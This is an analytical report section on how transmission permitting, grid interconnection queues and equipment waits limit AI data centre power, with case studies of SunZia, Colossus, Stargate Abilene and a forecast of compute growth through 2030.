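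## Transmission lines and grid connections

On-site generators can't supply all the data centres that AI companies want to build, so many will need the grid. A long American power line takes about ten years to complete, although crews spend only two or three of those years building it. Power plants and data centres also wait years for permission to connect, often behind projects that nobody will build.

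### Why a line takes ten years

New transmission lines take 5 to 20 years, and the average since 2005 has been over 10, according to the R Street Institute's *State Permitting Challenges*. The institute found only a weak link between a line's length and the time it took, which suggests that construction isn't the main cause of delay.

Before building a line, a developer has to plan it, settle who will pay for it and get permits. A line usually needs approval from each state it crosses, and a state may object to a line that mostly benefits its neighbours. Federal agencies also review lines that cross federal land. Interstate gas pipelines are easier to permit because one federal commission can approve the whole route.

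Transmission line permits take six and a half years on average, according to the Atlantic Council's *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low-cost, reliable, and abundant energy* (2026). The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, found that federal reviews average 4.3 years and range from 1 to 11. Only 3.5% of projects in the 2010s needed the most rigorous kind of review, but they made up 26% of the miles of new line (Niskanen Center's *Evidence-based recommendations for overcoming barriers to federal transmission permitting*).

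Disputes can add years more. S&P Global (2025) reported that a ballot initiative and lawsuits in Maine delayed a 145-mile line from Canada by about two years and added over $500 million to its cost. But the Niskanen Center cautions that there is little research on how much lawsuits delay lines in general, and that landowners, local governments and weak finances also delay projects. *How Grid Projects Get Stuck* (2024), an MIT paper, followed three long lines with different developers and strategies, and found that all three took roughly 15 years to reach construction.

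These figures come from different samples, so they give only a rough split of the ten years:

| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Planning and deciding who pays | 1 to 3 years |
| Permits | 4 to 7 years |
| Disputes | None to several years, partly overlapping with permits |
| Construction and testing | 2 to 3 years |

Equipment is becoming a second cause of delay. In the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), manufacturers and buyers reported waits of two to three years for cables and more than five for the direct-current cables that carry power long distances. Few developers will buy cable while they are still waiting for permits, because they may never be allowed to lay it.

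### SunZia, 2006 to 2026

SunZia is a 550-mile line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona. Its developers conceived it in 2006, according to the Miami Herald, and permitting began in 2009, according to Senator Heinrich's office. The later dates come from SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Annual Progress Report* (2026) and Reuters' *Biggest ever US clean energy project is complete after nearly two decades*.

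| Stage | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Early planning | 2006–2009 | 3 |
| Permitting, up to the first federal approval | 2009–2015 | 6 |
| Rights to cross federal land, more permits, redesigns and new owners | 2015–2023 | 8 |
| Construction | 2023–2025 | 2 |
| Testing and full operation | 2025–2026 | 1 |

Construction and testing took about three of the 20 years, which is about as long as it takes to build a large data centre. One redesign, from alternating to direct current, meant engineers had to repeat their study of the line's effect on neighbouring grids, which took from September 2022 to May 2023.

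### How many miles get built

Published mileage figures differ more than tenfold because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025) | New lines of 345 kilovolts (kV) or more | 888 in 2024; nearly 4,000 in 2013 |
| Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) | New, upgraded and rebuilt lines of 69 kV or more | 8,700 to 12,500 a year, 2016–2023 |
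| FERC's *State of the Markets 2025* (2026) | New lines and upgrades | Over 7,000 in 2025 |

FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, oversees interstate electricity markets. Two thirds of the miles in the Department of Energy's count are 69 or 138 kV lines, which mostly serve local areas, and only 4% are lines of 500 kV or more. The 888 miles are therefore the better measure of long-distance lines. pv magazine's *Transmission build last year was at one-fifth the pace needed* (2025) compares them with a target of 5,000 miles a year, but that target describes the cheapest future grid, with a lot of wind and solar power, rather than what AI needs.

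American crews and factories could once build large lines over four times as fast as they did in 2024, with 4,000 miles finished in 2013. Much of that total came from Texas, which decided in 2008 to build about 3,600 miles of line to its windy west and finished within six years. Texas has its own grid, so one state regulator could approve the routes and spread the cost over all customers. According to *How Grid Projects Get Stuck*, the state also consulted the public early in exchange for faster permits.

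### How a power plant joins the grid

Interconnection is the process of studying, approving and building a connection for a new power plant or large user. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes the steps for a power plant. Engineers add the plant to a computer model of the grid at peak demand, look for lines or transformers it would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrading them. The developer can then withdraw or continue to a second study, in which engineers design the physical connection. If the developer accepts the final cost, it signs an agreement and the utility builds the upgrades.

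When a project withdraws from the connection queue, engineers can have to redo their studies of the projects behind it. Suppose plant A was going to pay for a bigger transformer that plant B also needs. If A drops out, the engineers have to study B again, and B may have to pay for the transformer instead. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a wind farm's bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. Grid operators now study projects in groups, so that one withdrawal matters less.

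Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published its newest queue data in July 2026. The American Public Power Association summarised the main findings:

- Projects with a combined capacity of 2,061 GW were waiting at the end of 2025, down 10% in a year.
- Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had withdrawn.
- The median project took well over three years to get an agreement and over five to start operating.
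- Gas plants in the queue rose 86% to 253 GW, but only 18% of that, or about 46 GW, had a draft or signed agreement.

The queue is therefore a poor guide to future supply. Over 40% of projects withdraw even after signing an interconnection agreement. A shorter queue doesn't prove that connections are getting faster either, because withdrawals also shorten it. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) attributes the large withdrawals of late 2025 partly to tax changes and to study deadlines that forced developers to decide whether to proceed. The record volume of agreements that several regions signed in 2025 is a better sign, as are the faster timelines of early 2026 described in Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

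Texas connects power plants to the grid about two years faster than the rest of the country, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, lets a plant start before the utility has finished every upgrade, as long as the plant cuts its output when lines are full. This is called "connect and manage". Other regions offer a similar option, but developers request full service for 87% of the capacity in those regions' queues, because only plants with full service can collect the payments those regions make for being available at peak demand. A bill in Congress would require the other regional grid operators to offer a version of connect and manage.

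### How a data centre joins the grid

A data centre usually applies to its local utility for a grid connection. The utility checks whether the nearby lines and substations can carry the load and whether the region has enough power plants. Records of how long data centres wait to connect are much sparser than those for power plants, and most describe the worst cases.

| Region | What large users have faced |
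|---|---|
| PJM (Illinois to the Atlantic) | Up to seven years in Northern Virginia, according to CSIS; no new data centre agreements in central Ohio from March 2023 to mid-2025 |
| ERCOT (Texas) | 143.5 GW of data centre requests in October 2025, against record demand of about 86 GW, according to Works in Progress |
| MISO (Minnesota to Louisiana) | Meta announced a site in Louisiana in December 2024; the utility plans to finish the first new gas plants for it in late 2028 |
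| California | Two finished data centres in Silicon Valley stood without power |

The 143.5 GW requested in Texas is more than four times the 30 GW that all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025, so developers can't be planning to build all of it. Some ask several utilities for power for the same data centre and will build only where they get the earliest date. Others have no customer yet and hope to sell the site with its place in the queue. A utility that plans for every request will order too much equipment, which its other customers will pay for, but ignoring the requests may make it years late in supplying the data centres that do get built.

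Making developers pay for the power they request deters speculative requests, but a lot of serious demand remains. In 2025, AEP Ohio, a utility in PJM, introduced a contract that makes large data centres pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less. Requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. PJM also tightened its checks, and its forecast of 2032 peak demand across AEP's multi-state territory fell by 6.1 GW, or 15%, according to FERC.

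### China and Ireland

China's grid companies can build a line several times longer than SunZia in a fraction of the total time. Crews started building the Changji–Guquan line, which runs about 2,000 miles from Xinjiang to eastern China, in early 2016 and finished around the end of 2018. The line entered full service in 2019 and can carry 12 GW, four times as much as SunZia. Construction took only about a year longer than SunZia's, so most of the difference in total time between the two countries comes before construction starts.

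State Grid, the line's state-owned developer, plans, finances and owns most of China's long-distance network. The central government approves the routes, local governments arrange the land, and landowners have little power to stop a project. China also builds power plants faster than the US. It added over 500 GW of generating capacity in 2025, mostly solar and wind, compared with 56 GW in the US by FERC's count.

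The Chinese system also has drawbacks. People along the route have less say, and planners have sometimes built lines before there was enough power to fill them, though unused capacity is less of a problem for AI than a lack of lines. An 8 GW line from Gansu to Hunan, which opened in 2017, ran at less than half its capacity for years.

Grid constraints have directly limited the growth of data centres in Ireland. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and most of them are around Dublin. In late 2021 the energy regulator told the grid operator to consider whether a proposed data centre was in a constrained area and could supply its own power. The operator then stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin, and expected the pause to last until about 2028. In December 2025 the regulator began allowing new connections again for data centres that provide generators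 or batteries to match their whole demand. Ireland's AI industry is too small for this to affect the world total, and developers could build elsewhere unless every large region imposed a similar pause.

### Using the grid's idle hours

The 76 GW of spare capacity that Epoch AI counted on comes from the Duke University study *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), which estimated how many large users the grid could serve when demand is below its peak.

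They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that together serve 95% of American peak demand. To each area they added a new user that draws constant power, and cut that user back whenever total demand would have passed the area's highest past peak for the season. They then increased the new user's size until the cuts reached a chosen share of its yearly electricity use:

| Share of yearly use cut | New demand the grid could serve | Hours a year with some cut |
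|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

Cutting a year's electricity use by 0.25% is the same as switching off completely for 22 hours (0.0025 × 8,760). Most cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over 85 hours a year, with each cut lasting 1.7 hours on average. In almost 90% of those hours, the new users could keep at least half their load running.

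Leaving a finished 1 GW data centre idle costs about $1.3 billion a year in capital, and 0.25% of that is about $3 million. A developer who can start a year earlier by accepting power cuts should therefore do so, even if lost sales make the cuts many times more expensive. But cloud companies promise customers nearly continuous service, and they worry that once a utility has the right to cut their power, 85 hours of cuts could turn into several hundred.

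Norris and colleagues present the 76 GW as a first estimate. It assumes that an area can always meet its past peak demand again and that power can flow freely within the area. A crowded part of the network may have no room for a data centre even when the region as a whole has plenty. The estimate also leaves out the time plants need to start up and the repairs that operators schedule for months of low demand. New users would make those repairs harder to schedule.

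PJM shows why the first assumption matters. For the year starting in June 2027, it couldn't buy enough capacity to meet its own reliability target and fell 6.5 GW short, according to FERC. Part of the shortfall comes from data centres that PJM expects to connect, so making those flexible would help. But PJM can't count on having spare plants at the peak. The Duke study also finds only modest room in PJM, about 18 GW with cuts of 0.5%, while CSIS expects the Virginia cluster alone to reach 20 GW or more by 2030, most of it new.

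Flexibility would also run out quickly. If half of new AI capacity is in the US and its power needs keep growing 1.8-fold a year, the US will add about 73 GW of AI capacity from 2026 to 2028 (12 + 22 + 39). That would use nearly all of the 76 GW, even if electric cars and factories used none of it.

### Trials and new rules

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, by Colangelo and colleagues, describes the best-known field trial, held in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2025. Software slowed or paused less urgent jobs on a cluster of 256 AI chips, which cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours at peak demand while urgent jobs kept to their agreed speed. Google had already reduced its machine-learning work during three periods of grid stress in Omaha in 2024. Both trials show that the technique works, but a 1 GW site has hundreds of thousands of chips, and a company serving paying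 customers may have fewer jobs it can pause.

Cryptocurrency mines cut back much further. FERC staff tracked one whose demand fell from over 200 MW to nearly zero when power prices were high. Its machines earn little per unit of electricity, so its owner loses almost nothing by stopping. AI chips earn far more, so their owners will need a stronger reason than the price of power to cut back.

Large users that switch off too suddenly create a different problem. In July 2024, a fault on a Northern Virginia power line caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power within seconds, and the grid lost 1.5 GW of demand. Operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. Cuts in demand therefore have to be gradual and under the grid operator's control.

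Regulators have begun to offer faster or cheaper connections to users who accept such control:

| Place | Rule | What the large user accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Senate Bill 6, 2025 | ERCOT can order cuts before and during emergencies |
| SPP (the central plains) | Fast studies, with a target of 90 days | Supporting power plants nearby, or interruptible service |
| PJM | FERC order of December 2025 on data centres next to power plants | Less than full service from the grid, permanently or until upgrades are ready |
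| Ireland | New connection policy, December 2025 | Generators or batteries to match its demand |

In October 2025, the Department of Energy asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting large users. Utilities may have little choice but to offer data centres provisional connections that the utility can interrupt. The consultant Rob Gramlich says in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that utilities generally don't connect customers they can't serve reliably. A data centre that turned down a provisional connection would then have to wait years for full service.

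### New wires on old towers

Utilities can also send more power through existing lines by replacing the wires (reconductoring). As a wire carries more current, it heats up, stretches and sags towards the ground. Most American lines have aluminium strands around a steel core. Newer wires have a core of carbon fibre or another composite, which is lighter and stretches less, so the same towers can hold more aluminium and the wire can safely run hotter.

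*Accelerating Transmission Expansion by Using Advanced Conductors in Existing Right-of-Way* (Chojkiewicz et al., 2024) estimates that replacing an existing line's wires with advanced conductors can roughly double its capacity for less than half the cost of a new line. The work often takes one to three years, because the utility already has the land and needs few new permits. In southern Texas, a sister company of AEP Ohio replaced the wires on 240 miles of circuit by early 2016, mostly without switching the power off.

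Reconductoring helps most on short lines, where heat limits how much power the wires can carry. On lines longer than about 50 miles, the voltage often drops too far before the wires overheat, so the utility needs other equipment as well. Doubling a line's capacity can also overload the transformers at each end, and the utility then has to wait for new ones. Sensors that measure wind and temperature are a cheaper option, since they let the utility send more power when wind cools the wires.

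### Money, rules and equipment

AI companies can pay to shorten only part of the wait for a grid connection. They can finance new wires, substations and batteries, pay deposits so that a utility orders equipment early, and choose a site near a strong part of the network. These steps can save a year or more, but a utility still cannot skip a federal review or build across a state that has refused permission.

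Rules therefore account for most of the ten years a new line takes and most of the three years a power plant waits for an agreement. Both can go much faster when one regulator approves the routes and plants can connect before every upgrade is complete, as in Texas. But changing the rules now would be too late for most new long-distance lines to open by 2030, because planning and construction would take three years or more even with instant permits. Faster connections for plants and flexible data centres could help within a year or two, because they use lines that already exist.

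Large transformers and direct-current cables can take longer to arrive than crews need to build the line, so equipment sets the minimum time. Today developers can wait for much of this equipment while they wait for permits, which reduces the delay it adds. If governments cut permitting to two years, equipment would become the main cause of delay on many lines unless factories expanded or buyers ordered before they had approval.

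## What construction records show

AI data centres are opening late, as we would expect if long waits for transformers, turbines and grid connections were holding AI back. But so far the delays at the largest sites have mostly lasted months, and the record size for a single site has grown faster than AI's total power needs. The common claim that nearly half of planned American data centres are delayed or cancelled began as a global forecast.

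### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public record of AI data centres. Its researchers find them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, according to its *Methodology*. In the images, rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

The cooling units matter most, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and converts the result into IT power, which covers the chips and other electronics but not the cooling:

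IT power = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other heat

facility power = IT power × 1.2 to 1.4

At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Company statements and permits for backup generators provide other checks. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site listed at 1,000 MW probably has between 700 and 1,400 MW of IT power.

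The database covered about 46% of the AI computing capacity running worldwide on 3 December 2026, although the share could be from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI estimated the 96 sites in the database in late November at 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW of facility power. Most of the sites are in the United States.

### How fast the largest sites grow

The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing every seven, which equals 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year. Computing per unit of power has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, the same rate as in the chip sales data. The table shows the main steps, based on data from Epoch AI and its page on xAI's second Memphis site, *Colossus 2*.

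| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon's New Carlisle, Indiana | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.1 million |

The computing capacity of the largest data center may now grow more slowly. In *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, Cottier (2026) expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The largest site due by November 2027 would have 3.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 4.5 million if the trend continued. Epoch AI may have missed a site, but one that size would be hard to hide and would need to be under construction already.

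In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) reported that gigawatt sites can take two years or less to build. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. None of the sites had reached 1 GW at the time. Colossus 2 has since reached it about 16 months after construction began, New Carlisle after roughly two years, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, after about 29 months.

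Epoch AI measures build time from the start of land clearing or construction, by which point the developer may have spent years getting land, permits and a promise of power. The SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the time from buying land to delivering a data centre at more than four years in some cases. A two-year build is therefore evidence that crews work fast once they can start, but it is little guide to how long the developer waited beforehand.

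### Colossus: gas first, grid later

xAI began its first Colossus data centre in April 2024 by converting a former Electrolux building in Memphis, so it did not have to build the shell. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the site had about 25,000 H100-equivalents running by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September. Mobile gas generators had started arriving only four months earlier. Aerial photographs later showed 35 gas turbines, although the original permit covered 15, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects.

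Grid power followed in stages. By May 2025 the site was receiving 150 MW from the local utility, and xAI had requested another 150 MW. A third substation looked complete that September, but cables connecting it to the building did not appear in images until February 2026. By then the site had 340 MW of IT power. If xAI had waited for the grid before installing chips, it would have lost much of a year and a half of computing.

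Colossus 2 repeated the method on a larger scale:

| Date | IT power | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 0 | Land clearing beside an existing building |
| September 2025 | 0 | Cooling for 200 MW in place; turbines not fully connected |
| October 2025 | 239 MW | First 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors running |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | Second group of 110,000 processors running |
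| June 2026 | 946 MW | At least 220,000 more processors running |
| February 2027 (planned) | 1,531 MW | Third building finished |

The turbines stand at an old power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state border. Epoch AI suggests that xAI chose Mississippi to get faster approval. The company, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXSI, says it has since agreed with the state's environmental regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines there as it starts up a permanent 1.2 GW supply. It also appears to have avoided the American queue for grid equipment, since Knuhtsen and colleagues think it used transformers and circuit breakers from the Chinese manufacturer Sieyuan.

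Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that xAI had taken six months to bring this site to 200 MW, compared with about 15 months for its rivals. The cooling was in place by then, but the chips started about two months later. In January 2026, Elon Musk claimed that the site had reached 1 GW, but Epoch AI counted only 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026). The site did not pass 1 GW of facility power until around June.

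Few developers have completed data centres with on-site power. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counted four completed in 18 months, with 2 GW between them. xAI's generators alone had a capacity of 1.5 GW.

### Abilene and the grid

No gigawatt site in these records is a clear case of finished buildings waiting only for a grid connection, as happened at two smaller data centres in Silicon Valley. The closest is Abilene, the main site of Stargate, a $500 billion project by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank.

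The developer, Crusoe, began clearing land in May 2024. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first building opened in September 2025 and the second in December. An older 200 MW substation was enough for those two. Crusoe was adding a 1 GW substation and a gas plant for the other six buildings. The substation was unfinished in September 2025, nearly complete in January 2026 and apparently complete by July. The gas plant looked complete in March.

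Buildings 3 and 4 also looked complete in March, as scheduled in their building permits. Epoch AI at first counted them as running from 1 April. Its *Changelog* records that it moved this estimate to late May after Oracle posted on 22 April that only 200 MW was operational. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six buildings. Epoch AI assumes that the last two opened around 1 November, based on the pace of the earlier ones.

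The timing fits a wait for power, but no source says that the substation caused the delay. Installing chips takes months and can't be seen from above. Winter weather in January also damaged the liquid cooling and shut the data centres down for a few days, according to Sightline Climate's *OpenAI's Texas pullback, $32bn to privatize AES* (2026).

Amazon started building New Carlisle for the AI company Anthropic at around the same time, using grid power. It passed 1 GW in March 2026, well before Abilene. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* concludes that the first gigawatt data centre was powered by the grid rather than jet engines. Building with grid power was also cheaper. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt with the gas plants, while a typical building without chips costs $9 billion to $11 billion.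 But Colossus 2 used gas and grew faster than either site, so the comparison doesn't prove that the grid is quicker. A developer that can buy power from a utility has less reason to build a power plant.

### The other Stargate sites

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found construction or land clearing at all seven American sites in April. Together, the sites would have over 9 GW of facility power.

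| Site | Planned capacity | Power | Planned completion | Progress in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Gas and grid | 2026 | Partly operating |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | Late 2028 | Roofing the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Late 2028 | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site | Late 2028 | Frame and roof of the first building |
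| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid | Late 2028 | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid | Late 2028 | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Grid | Unknown | Some land cleared |

A project in New Mexico shows how on-site power can replace one wait with another. The developers first planned to use gas turbines, and one application left the models open, "depending on availability for purchase". State officials found that emissions could exceed the limit for a simpler permit, so in April Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells. These still need gas, but the State Land Office had refused in March to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power before 2029. In November, Epoch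 AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still gave 2028 as the completion date.

### Promised and actual dates

The next table compares expected dates with what happened. Epoch AI made its forecasts in November 2025, using permits and the state of construction.

| Milestone | Expected | Source of the date | Reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, 1 GW | January 2026 | Epoch AI | March 2026 | 2 months |
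| Colossus 2, 1 GW | February 2026 | Epoch AI | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Abilene, 1 GW | July 2026 | Epoch AI | About November 2026 | 4 months |
| Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | March 2026 | Epoch AI | April 2026 | 1 month |
| Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, 1 GW | March 2026 | Epoch AI | Not by late November 2026 | Over 8 months |
| Abilene, buildings 3 and 4 | March 2026 | Building permits | Late May 2026 or later | At least 2 months |
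| Nebius, New Jersey, first 50 MW | September 2025 | Developer | January or February 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

The Atlanta site may simply be smaller than Epoch AI first thought. Epoch AI called 1 GW "borderline" from the start. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, due to reach 1 GW in May, is missing because Epoch AI has since changed which buildings it counts.

These forecasts were made late in construction, so an error of a few months is large. At the four sites in Epoch AI's data that reached their milestones, the remaining work took roughly 1.3 to 2.2 times as long as expected. Delays are longer for later phases. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish the Wisconsin site in September 2027, and it now expects the second quarter of 2028.

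The delays had several causes. At the Nebius site, late deliveries added two months, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than putting up the building. Core Scientific, which was building data centres in Texas and elsewhere for the cloud company CoreWeave, blamed permits, bad weather and a redesign to fit Nvidia's new chips. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed. Nobody in these cases blamed a shortage of copper or any other metal.

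If every site opened four months late, AI would have about 18% less power at any given date than it would otherwise, assuming power grows 1.8-fold a year. The growth rate would not change unless the delays kept getting longer.

### Chips waiting for power

Some executives say they have more chips than places to run them. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that his problem was a lack of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready, and no longer the supply of chips. He said chips could sit in inventory because he had nowhere to plug them in. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2025 that power was the company's biggest constraint. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a vendor's blog post, says that Microsoft disclosed $80 billion of cloud orders it could not fulfil because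 of power constraints.

These statements are good evidence that power was the binding constraint for some companies at the time. Nadella's is more credible than executives' usual claim to investors that demand exceeds supply, because it included the unflattering admission that Microsoft had bought chips too early. But a warm shell needs more than electricity, so slow construction could have been part of the problem.

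Nobody has published the number of chips that are idle for lack of power. Sales were growing so fast at the end of 2025 that a fifth of all the computing capacity ever bought had been bought in the previous three months. Idle chips are therefore normal, and they indicate a power shortage only if they stay idle longer than installation takes.

### Where "nearly half" comes from

*Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) summarised a study that the research firm Sightline Climate published in February 2026. The study covered 777 data centres larger than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024. Developers worldwide planned to open at least 16 GW in 2026, across about 140 projects, but only 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had no visible progress, although construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity was delayed. Wang concluded that 30 to 50%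 of the 2026 capacity might open late.

Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that Sightline Climate predicted delays rather than counting them, and had found only nine cancellations. Sightline named power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition as causes, and Wang also mentioned a shortage of labour.

The claim then changed as others repeated it:

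- **February.** Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, added that some of the projects might never open. Wang's own headline had encouraged this by saying that half of the pipeline "may not materialize".
- **April.** Bloomberg applied the figures to the US and emphasised the country's dependence on Chinese electrical equipment. GlobeSt's *Data centers stall as US-China trade tensions deepen* (2026) summarised this as almost half of the data centres planned for 2026 facing delay or cancellation.
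- **Soon afterwards.** A headline put the forecast in the past tense, in Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026).
- **October.** An equipment-moving company treated the worldwide 16 GW as American capacity in ProLift's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026).

Latitude Media reported that the 16 GW originally forecast was nearly triple what developers had built in 2025, which makes the 2025 figure a little under 6 GW. If 30 to 50% of the 16 GW were delayed, developers would still open 8 to 11 GW, about 1.4 to 2 times as much as in 2025.

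Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute the data itself. They say that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the US. They also say that SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by only about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so outsiders can't check most of it. The forecast also already allowed for delays, so its stability doesn't mean that sites open when their owners promised.

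Satellite evidence suggests that delays are common even where crews are at work. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that SynMax, an analytics company, found signs of likely delay at about 40% of AI construction sites. SynMax expected major projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others to finish more than three months late, though the companies denied being behind schedule. The first building at Shackelford was promised for the second half of 2026, and SynMax's estimates ranged from December 2026 to the end of 2027, according to LongPort's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment*. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* describes how the company checked its method against 168 projects. SynMax sells its forecasts, as SemiAnalysis does, but delays of this length match the table of promised and actual dates.

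### Why the counts disagree

Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a good chance of being completed. It also focuses on the biggest sites, whose owners can pay for early places in equipment queues. Its record therefore makes building look easier than it is for most developers. Wang found the worst delays among smaller and newer companies.

Delay counts have the opposite bias because they include projects that were never firm. Many requests for grid connections aren't firm either. In Texas, data centre requests grew from 143.5 GW to over 350 GW in the six months to April 2026. Wood Mackenzie counted 331 GW of disclosed projects in the whole US, less than the Texas requests alone, according to Solar Builder's *U.S. data center development slows in Q1*.

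Two accurate counts of late capacity can differ widely if they include different projects. Suppose developers promise 20 GW for one year, half from well-funded sites under construction and half from announcements without land or finance. If 9 GW of the first half opens on time and none of the second half does, then 10% of the capacity under construction is late, compared with 55% of all the capacity announced.

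A data centre may still be built after a plan is cancelled. OpenAI and Oracle dropped an expansion at Abilene in March 2026 after disagreements over finance and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 MW site. A count of cancellations would include the expansion, although construction continues there.

Both methods miss the data centres that nobody announced because a utility had already refused them power. They also reflect old decisions. Wang points out that developers planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before the worst shortages of labour and equipment. Local opposition has grown since then. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that it caused more setbacks in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Most of the projects that opposition stopped were at an early stage, so opening dates would not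 reflect their loss until around 2028 or later.

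## Testing a compute forecast against the physical limits

If AI companies can get only 200 GW of power by the end of 2030, AI computing will be about 1.1 years behind its current trend by then. Chip production or finance could slow growth before power does. AI progress could slow less than computing, because it also comes from better algorithms.

### How much power the trend needs

AI chips needed about 30 GW of facility power at the end of 2025. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be 98 times larger by the end of 2030 (2.5⁵). Over the same five years, an efficiency gain of 1.4-fold a year lets each watt do 5.4 times as much computing (1.4⁵). The power required is therefore:

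30 GW × 98 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 545 GW

The supply side is much less certain, so the calculation uses three paths, each adding the same amount of power every year:

- **Low, 19 GW a year.** AI companies get the lower estimate of what turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar panels can provide on site, and nothing more from the grid.
- **Middle, 34 GW a year.** On-site power provides about 23 GW and the world's grids provide 11 GW.
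- **High, 64 GW a year.** On-site power provides 27 GW. The grids provide 37 GW, which over five years would use all 76 GW of idle American capacity and about 110 GW elsewhere.

The middle path reaches 200 GW in 2030. That is a little above what 30 GW of new data centres a year would give, the most that Yergin and colleagues expect, and about half of what Europe 2031 projects. With 200 GW, computing in 2030 would be 36 times its 2025 level (200 ÷ 30 × 5.4), compared with 98 times on the trend. The shortfall is a factor of 2.7, which converts into years like this:

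years behind = log(shortfall) ÷ log(yearly growth factor) = log 2.7 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 1.1

Computing that grows 2.5-fold a year takes 1.1 years to grow 2.7-fold, so the world would have as much computing at the end of 2030 as the trend had reached in late 2029.

| Supply path | Power in 2030 | Computing compared with 2025 | Years behind the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 545 GW | 98 times | 0 |
| High | 350 GW | 63 times | 0.5 |
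| Middle | 200 GW | 36 times | 1.1 |
| Low | 125 GW | 22 times | 1.6 |

Computing on the middle path will take longer than 1.1 years to reach the trend's 2030 level, because it grows more slowly than the trend. It grows 36-fold in five years, or 2.05-fold a year, and at that rate the missing factor of 2.7 takes 1.4 years (log 2.7 ÷ log 2.05). The wait could be 2.1 years if AI still adds only 34 GW a year after 2030, because computing would then be growing only about 1.6-fold a year.

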